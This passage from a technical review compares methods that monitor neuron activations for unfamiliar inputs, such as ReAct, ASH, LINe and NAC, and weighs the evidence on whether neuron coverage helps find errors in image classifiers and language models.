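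Extreme outputs are informative despite *ReAct*'s success. They make the energy score misleading because they strongly influence the class scores, but an output far above its usual level is itself a sign of an unfamiliar input, and a range monitor would use it as one.

*ASH* seems to strongly support monitoring only activated neurons. On the same network and photographs, ASH-B reduced FPR95 to 22.7% while removing 65% of the outputs, and ASH-S reduced it to 22.8% while removing 90%. With 90% removed, the network classified 74.98% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.13% before. The strongest outputs were almost enough for the network's own task, as in the language models that skip weak outputs.

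The evidence about detection is less clear because removing the weak outputs alone, as ASH-P does, worked much less well, with an FPR95 of 50.3%. The two better versions also use the layer's original total, which includes the removed outputs.

Djurisic and colleagues also tried replacing the remaining outputs with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of the outputs removed, this version had an FPR95 of 45.4%, better than the unaltered network's 58.4%. The random numbers carry no information about the input, so the improvement must come from which neurons were among the strongest. By contrast, the five-value feature in *DeepSonar* keeps the outputs and discards the neurons' identities.

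They also found that ASH-S always worked better with a separate threshold for each input than with a single threshold calculated from the training data. *FakeSpotter* and *DeepSonar* calculate each layer's threshold from the training data.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

In *LINe*, Ahn, Park and Kim (2023) counted the neurons with outputs above zero in a network's last hidden layer. ImageNet photographs activated most of the neurons, while photographs of textures and of plants and animals from another collection activated fewer. This is compatible with the high outputs that Sun and colleagues found, since an unfamiliar input can activate a few neurons very strongly and leave many others off, as the out-of-distribution input in the four-neuron example does.

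Their method, *LINe*, clips outputs as *ReAct* does, but does so to count activated neurons. If the limit is low enough, every activated neuron adds the same amount to the sum of the outputs. With a limit of 0.2 in the four-neuron example, each adds 0.2, so the scores become 0.8 for four activated neurons and 0.4 for two.

*LINe* also keeps only the neurons that matter for the predicted class. Ahn and colleagues consider output size insufficient for judging a neuron's importance, so they estimate how much the class score would change if the neuron's output *a<sub>i</sub>* were zero:

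$$s_i = \left| a_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} \right|$$

They average this over the training images of each class and keep the neurons with the highest averages, along with the most important weights. In the last hidden layer, the derivative is the outgoing weight, so *s<sub>i</sub>* is the absolute value of the neuron's contribution. Using the absolute value avoids the problem in *DeepCon*, which overlooked neuron Q in the earlier example because its contribution was negative.

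*LINe* and *ASH* can be compared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, because both papers used a DenseNet classifier and the same six collections of out-of-distribution images. They also list identical results for the earlier methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 26.55% | 0.946 | 68.45% | 0.812 |
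| *ReAct* | 26.45% | 0.950 | 62.27% | 0.845 |
| ASH-P | 23.45% | 0.952 | 64.53% | 0.827 |
| ASH-B | 20.23% | 0.960 | 48.73% | 0.880 |
| ASH-S | 15.05% | 0.966 | 41.40% | 0.900 |
| *LINe* | 14.71% | 0.970 | 35.67% | 0.887 |

*LINe* has the lowest FPR95 on both datasets, but ASH-S has a higher AUC than LINe on CIFAR-100. *ReAct* nearly halved FPR95 on ImageNet but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, so the harm from extreme outputs depends on the network and the data.

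### Measuring how familiar each neuron's state is

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, object that a threshold reduces neurons to two states and discards useful detail about how their outputs are distributed. (They direct this criticism partly at *LINe*, which it fits only in part, since outputs below the clipping limit keep their exact values.) Their method, NAC, starts by combining each neuron's output *z<sub>i</sub>* with its influence on the network's decision:

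$$\hat{z}_i = \sigma\!\left(\alpha\, z_i\, \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i}\right)$$

*D* measures how far the network's class probabilities are from being all equal, σ is the sigmoid function, and α controls its steepness. A neuron's state lies between 0 and 1, and it is exactly 0.5 for any ReLU neuron whose output is zero.

NAC then checks how common that state was in training. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and estimates the density κ<sub>i</sub> of training inputs in each one. The neuron's score is

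$$\Phi_i = \frac{\min(\kappa_i(\hat{z}_i),\, r)}{r}$$

where *r* is the density at which a state counts as fully familiar. Suppose there are 50 intervals, each 0.02 wide, and 1,000 training images. An interval with 40 images has a density of 0.04 / 0.02, or 2. If *r* is 1, a new input in that interval scores 1. An interval with five images has a density of 0.25 and scores 0.25, while an empty interval scores 0. NAC averages the scores over all the neurons in a layer, adds the averages from several layers and flags inputs with a low total.

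A neuron that is off therefore raises the score if it was off for most training images, and lowers the score if it was on for nearly all of them.

Liu and colleagues tested output and influence separately and together. In one late layer of an ImageNet classifier, with photographs of plants and animals as the out-of-distribution inputs, FPR95 was 35.7% with outputs alone, 33.6% with the influence term alone, and 16.6% with the product of the two. This is good evidence that output size alone doesn't fully indicate which neurons matter for detection.

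Liu and colleagues' case against binary states is less direct, because they didn't test a two-state version of NAC. The closest experiment varied the number of intervals on CIFAR-10. FPR95 was 23.5% with 50 intervals and only slightly worse, at 25.2%, with 10. More detail about each neuron helped only up to a point, since FPR95 rose to 40.4% with 1,000 intervals, an increase they attribute to overfitting the training sample.

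### Comparison with detectors that use complete outputs

The same paper compares NAC with 21 other methods on OpenOOD, a benchmark with fixed datasets and settings. The table shows AUC for five of them. KNN measures the distance from an input's layer outputs to those of the nearest training examples, and ViM combines a layer's outputs with the class scores. Neither selects neurons by how active they are. The ImageNet figures average the published results over three out-of-distribution collections.

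| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReAct* | 0.904 | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.857 |
| *ASH* | 0.785 | 0.806 | 0.957 | 0.516 |
| KNN | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.908 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| NAC | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.953 | 0.932 |

Removing weak outputs, as *ASH* does, can work very well, but it doesn't work reliably across networks. *ASH* is the best of the five methods on ResNet-50 but barely better than guessing on ViT-B/16, a transformer. This is probably because the transformer's last hidden layer doesn't end in a ReLU, so its outputs can be strongly negative, and *ASH* removes these along with other low values. *ASH* also scored only 0.785 on CIFAR-10, far below the 0.966 that Djurisic and colleagues reported for ASH-S with a different network and different out-of-distribution images.

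KNN and ViM are more consistent, with AUCs above 0.9 on three of the four networks and above 0.8 on the fourth. They beat both ReAct and ASH on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the transformer, but lose to both on ResNet-50. NAC, which uses both strong and weak states of every neuron, has the highest AUC of the five on every network except ResNet-50.

NAC did worse than KNN when CIFAR-100 was the ordinary data and photographs of places were the out-of-distribution inputs, with an AUC of 0.731 compared with 0.794. Its performance also depends on which layers it monitors. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.584 when it monitored just the last block of layers, and rose to 0.853 when Liu and colleagues added the block before it.

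None of the five methods uses on/off labels from a fixed threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how Cheng and colleagues' monitor or the neuron counts in *FakeSpotter* would rank against them.

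## Whether neuron coverage identifies inputs that reveal errors

If an activated neuron shows that an input relies on a rule the network has learned, a test set that activates more neurons tests more rules and should reveal more errors. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one input in the set activates, would then measure how good a test set is. *DeepTest* reported early evidence of a link between coverage and errors, but several later experiments found evidence against it.

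### Inputs generated to raise coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated images that raise coverage on purpose and checked whether they revealed more errors. They started from two standard adversarial attacks, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), and added a term that rewards coverage. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the search becomes

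$$\min_{\delta}\ \alpha\, L(h(x+\delta),\,y) + \lVert\delta\rVert + \lambda \sum_{l} \mathrm{div}(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\,U)$$

*δ* is the change to image *x*. The first term is low when the network *h* gives a label other than the correct one, *y*, and the second keeps the change small. The third measures how far the outputs of each layer *l* are from *U*, in which all neurons have equal outputs. For a layer of four neurons, outputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the third term its largest possible value, and outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 make it zero. The weight *λ* sets how much even outputs count relative to errors.

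Harel-Canada and colleagues tested eight networks with between 478 and 563,210 neurons. Four of the networks classified handwritten digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and two predicted steering angles from a car's camera. The researchers generated 2,095 test sets, each from 100 images, and measured coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. For each of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, counting 0.7 or more as strong.

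They did the same for two other properties of a good test set, naturalness and balance. They measured naturalness with two standard scores for generated images, leaving out the digits. Balance is how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes. The counts for balance below come from the published table of correlations.

| Property compared with coverage | Strong correlations in the predicted direction | All correlations in the predicted direction | Correlations in the opposite direction |
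|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 23 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 20 | 44 |
| Balance | 3 of 64 | 39 | 20 |

According to the paper's abstract, higher coverage leads to fewer errors found, less natural images and more biased predictions. The results best support the claim about naturalness. Most correlations between coverage and errors found are weak, so it is safer to conclude that there is no consistent relation. Most correlations between coverage and the balance of predictions are positive, though usually weak, which contradicts the claim about bias.

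The relation between neuron coverage and errors also depends on the threshold. Both strong correlations come from one digit classifier under the Carlini–Wagner attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for the same network and attack was −0.67.

The attacks became less successful as *λ*, the weight on coverage, grew. On average they fooled the network on 65% of images with *λ* at 0, 53% with *λ* at 1 and 35% with *λ* at 100,000. This is good evidence that pursuing coverage doesn't help an attack. It is weaker evidence that coverage itself does harm, because adding any goal, even one unrelated to neurons, could make the search less effective at causing errors.

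Harel-Canada and colleagues also showed that raising coverage can bias a test set. They ranked the ten digits by how many neurons 100 images of each activated. Averaged over ten thresholds, 8s ranked highest and 6s lowest. They then altered 300 images, 30 of each digit, to raise coverage. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, to 0.34, but the network now labelled 45% of the images as 8s. The search had raised coverage easily by making other digits resemble the one that activates the most neurons, but this is a poor way to find varied errors. The result fits the overlap experiment in *DeepXplore*, where activation also depended on the digit.

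Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined test sets made with the original *DeepXplore* and *DeepTest* programs. They found no strong correlation in the predicted direction for *DeepXplore* and only one, with balance, for *DeepTest*. Many of the generated driving images were completely white but kept their original steering angles as the correct answers, so a network's "failure" on one of them does not reveal a useful fault.

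### Ranking inputs by coverage and by uncertainty

Coverage could still help to choose which existing inputs to label. Unlabelled images are easy to collect, but people have to label them before anyone can tell whether the network classified them correctly. A good ranking puts the misclassified images first, so that labelling a small share reveals most of the errors.

*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of ranking inputs by coverage, both borrowed from ordinary software testing. The total method ranks each input by how many neurons it activates. The additional method repeatedly picks the input that activates the most neurons not yet covered. Suppose one input activates neurons B to F of the six-neuron layer, another activates C to F, and a third activates only A. The total method ranks them in that order, while the additional method moves the third input to second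 place because it covers A.

Their own method ignores the inner layers and uses only the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of class *i* for input *t*, the score is

$$\xi(t) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random from the network's probabilities differ. An input with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 scores 0.34, and one with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.64. The second input ranks higher because the network is less certain about it.

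Feng and colleagues measured how early each ranking places the misclassified inputs, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible order) to 1 (the best). A random order scores about 0.5. The table shows results for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits. The rankings based on coverage criteria use the additional method. Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one input.

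| Ranking by | 10,000 ordinary images | With 39,705 adversarial images added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 0.638 | 0.340 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.384 | 0.307 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.637 to 0.638 | 0.339 to 0.400 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.638 to 0.639 | 0.340 |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 1,000 | 0.599 | not finished in 12 hours |
| Top-*k* coverage | 0.023 | 0.001 |
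| *DeepGini* | 0.984 | 0.991 |

Uncertainty outperforms coverage by a wide margin, but we can learn little about neurons from some of the coverage scores. At a threshold of 0, a single image reaches the whole set's maximum coverage, and at 0.75, only 22 images are needed. The additional method then has nothing left to cover and falls back on the total method. For boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage, very few images push any neuron outside its training range, so most images tie. Three rows of the table have nearly identical scores, which suggests that those scores depend mainly on how the program ordered tied images.

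The score of 0.023 for top-*k* coverage is also suspicious. Every image has exactly *k* neurons in the top *k* of each layer, so the total method can't rank images. A random order would have scored about 0.5, so an almost perfectly wrong order is more likely to be an artefact of how the experiment handled the unranked images than a real property of them.

The result at a threshold of 0.75 is more informative because the number of activated neurons varies between images. A score of 0.384 means images that activated more neurons were less likely to be misclassified. This agrees with *LINe*, where unfamiliar images activated fewer neurons than ordinary ones. Reversing the order would have given 0.616, which is better than random but still far below *DeepGini*. A low count of activated neurons may therefore be a weak sign of an error, which is the opposite of the assumption behind coverage. *FakeSpotter*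 avoids this problem because its classifier learns from labelled examples whether a high or low count indicates a fake.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether training on the chosen images improves a network. They split the adversarial images in half, added the top-ranked 10% of one half to the training data, and tested the retrained network on the other half. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, accuracy averaged 96% with images chosen by *DeepGini* and between 83% and 85% with the other criteria.

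*DeepGini* also handles confident errors poorly. If a network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class, the score is close to zero and the image goes to the end of the queue. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such errors occur. A method that reads the inner layers might catch some of them, but it has to outperform this simple score to justify the extra work.

### Changes in neuron outputs under small alterations

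Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, do use the inner layers, but measure how much the outputs change instead of whether they exceed a threshold. They alter each image *x* slightly, for example by rotating or blurring it, to produce *x*′. The image's score is the total change over a set *M* of neurons:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_{i \in M} |N_i(x) - N_i(x')|$$

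where *N<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the output of neuron *i*. To save computation, *M* contains only the 10% of neurons that change most over a sample of images. The method then selects the images with the highest scores, on the reasoning that the network is least reliable where its neurons are least stable.

Their worked example has two neurons and four images. The last column, added here, shows which neurons would count as activated at a threshold of 0.75.

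| Image | Neuron 1: original → altered | Neuron 2: original → altered | Score | Activated on the original at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.20 | none |
| 2 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.30 | none |
| 4 | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.45 | 0.15 | neuron 1 |

Image 4 is the only one that activates a neuron, so it would rank first by coverage, but it ranks third by sensitivity score. Images 1 and 3 have identical outputs before the alteration, so no threshold could separate them.

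Huang and colleagues report that when they selected the top 5% of handwritten digit images by their score, LeNet-1 misclassified 81.8% of them. They report that this is about 20% higher than the results of the methods they compared it with, which included *DeepGini* and neuron coverage. The result suggests that neurons' outputs contain information about errors that coverage misses. However, Huang and colleagues created the candidate images by shifting, rotating, blurring and otherwise altering ordinary ones, and the score measures these same kinds of change. The advantage could be smaller for images that are difficult for other reasons, such as unusual handwriting.

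The score also doesn't treat activated neurons differently from inactivated ones. A neuron that rises from 0 to 0.5 counts as much as one that rises from 5 to 5.5. But the score gives more weight to neurons whose outputs vary on a larger scale, so rescaling a neuron can change the score, just as it can change most activation labels.

### Coverage criteria on language models

Most tests of coverage have used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformer language models. Lei Ma, first author of *DeepGauge*, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism of coverage comes partly from people who work on it.

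The main results cover BERT, which turns text into a representation; Llama-2, which generates text; and T5, which does both in separate parts. The largest model has about 7 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues adapted the models to four classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and also tested Llama-2 and T5 on translation and summarisation. They counted the outputs of attention and feed-forward modules as neurons and averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, so a neuron that responds strongly to one word in a long text can stay below the threshold.

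Ren and colleagues tested plain neuron coverage, the three range-based measures from *DeepGauge*, and two newer criteria. NLC measures how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together over the test set. A variant, NLC+, ignores inputs that would lower the total. Causality-aware coverage (CC) treats the network as a graph of causes and effects and measures the share of connections that the test set's outputs reveal. Ren and colleagues left out *DeepCT* because the number of neuron combinations it checks grows too fast for models of this size.

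#### Errors compared with harmless changes

Adding adversarial texts to a test set usually raises coverage, as *DeepGauge* had found for images. But adding any new text might raise it too, so Ren and colleagues included a control that the *DeepGauge* experiment lacked. They took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two versions of each, with similar misspellings or word changes. Only one of the two versions changed the model's answer. The table shows how much coverage rose under each criterion when they added one version or the other to the original texts.

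| Criterion | Llama-2 type: harmless / error | BERT type: harmless / error | T5 type: harmless / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.001 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 / 0.041 | 0.024 / 0.026 | 0.028 / 0.030 |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 100 | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.028 / 0.029 | 0.042 / 0.044 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.216 / 0.221 | 0.193 / 0.198 | 0.208 / 0.199 |
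| Strong neuron activation | 0.218 / 0.226 | 0.194 / 0.201 | 0.206 / 0.209 |
| NLC | −0.019 / −0.013 | −0.007 / −0.013 | −0.033 / −0.028 |
| CC | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.005 / 0.006 |

Almost all of the increase in coverage comes from adding altered texts, whether or not they cause errors. For Llama-2, boundary coverage rose by 0.221 with altered texts that caused errors and by 0.216 with harmless ones. The average advantage of errors is tiny. Ren and colleagues put it at 0.32 percentage points in their summary and 0.28 in their results, while their printed table gives about 0.23.

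Two relative differences, both in Llama-2, were larger than the average. At a threshold of 0.75, errors raised neuron coverage about twice as much as harmless changes did, and they raised CC about six times as much, although from a very small base. In tests on five subsamples, errors raised both criteria more than harmless changes did in all three types of model, and the difference was statistically significant. The criteria therefore respond to something associated with errors, but the effect is usually too small to be useful. A rise of 0.2 in boundary coverage could mean there are 5,000 errors or none.

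NLC fell in every case because it is based on variance, which can drop when new texts resemble existing ones. NLC+ avoids some of these drops, but its result depends on the order of the texts.

#### Variety and balance

The criteria were much better at distinguishing varied test sets from repetitive ones. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets, one the same size and one larger, made by repeatedly altering a small subset. A good criterion should give the different texts the highest value and the smaller repetitive set the lowest. The criteria did so in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and, according to the published tables, 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and CC passed every time. NLC and NLC+ together passed four of ten, and plain neuron coverage sometimes failed at low thresholds because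 nearly every neuron was covered.

A similar test compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts divided equally between two classes. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 cases. Part of this result is expected, since a larger set from the same source will usually activate at least as many neurons. Comparing the two sets of 5,000 is more informative because they are the same size. For Llama-2, boundary coverage rose only from 0.313 to 0.327 when the single-class set doubled in size, but reached 0.450 when the additional texts came from another class.

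#### Searching for errors

Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for errors. A program altered 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. Whenever an altered text raised coverage, the program queued it to be altered again. Each method produced 10,000 new texts for classification.

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 | Additional time |
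|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | none |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Plain neuron coverage found only 15 more errors than unguided search. Two samples of this size typically differ by around 50 by chance, so this is no evidence of a benefit. Combining all three criteria found 456 more, an increase of 29%. On translation and summarisation, the combination also damaged the models' output more than unguided search did, but it added more than two hours of computation.

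The gain may not come entirely from coverage. Texts that return to the queue accumulate several alterations, and heavily altered texts are more likely to change the model's answer. The combined method returns a text if any of the three criteria rises, so it probably returns more texts than the other methods. A control that returned the same number of randomly chosen texts would show whether choosing texts by coverage gives better starting points. Without this control, the experiment supports the combined method but not the idea that newly activated neurons lead to errors.

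### Coverage of a set and patterns of single inputs

These results are evidence against coverage as a measure of test quality, but coverage discards most of the information a detector could use. For BERT, the original 5,000 texts already covered every neuron at a threshold of 0.25, so no further text could raise coverage, even one with a very unusual on/off pattern. A monitor like the one Cheng and colleagues built could still flag such a text.

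Harel-Canada and colleagues raise a related objection to maximising coverage. A layer of *n* neurons has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible on/off patterns, but a single input that activates every neuron achieves full coverage with only one of them. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. One photograph containing both would cover both neurons, but a test set with only that photograph would include no vehicle without a stop sign, no stop sign without a vehicle, and no empty road. Inputs that leave the vehicle neuron off do not increase its coverage, although the network may fail precisely when no vehicle is present.

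On/off patterns may therefore still be useful for telling inputs apart, even though coverage failed to identify inputs that reveal errors. But that failure weakens the argument in *DeepSonar*, which relies on the testing literature for its claim that activated neurons are the ones to monitor. The larger experiments did not find that activating more neurons regularly revealed more errors, which would have indirectly supported the claim.

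### The case for keeping coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues found a lack of correlation and warn against making coverage the sole objective when generating tests, but they do not call it useless. They point out a similar problem in ordinary software, where a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes found that code coverage does not correlate strongly with how well a test suite finds faults. Programmers still use code coverage, with some reason, because tests cannot find a fault in a line they never execute. This argument is harder to apply to neural networks, because a neuron below the threshold may still affect the result.

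Supporters of coverage have also responded by designing criteria meant to work better, including NLC and CC. According to Ren and colleagues, the designers reported good results with both, and Yan, Chen and colleagues acknowledged both benefits and limits of coverage in a 2024 re-examination. The results on language models support this response only for CC, which was consistently higher for errors than for harmless changes. NLC did worse than the simpler criteria it was meant to improve on.

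Ren and colleagues see more promise in using coverage to choose varied and balanced samples when there is too much data to label or train on. Their results on variety and balance support this. However, the digit experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues suggests that a program that selects inputs only to raise coverage may choose too many 8s and too few 6s, because some classes activate more neurons than others.
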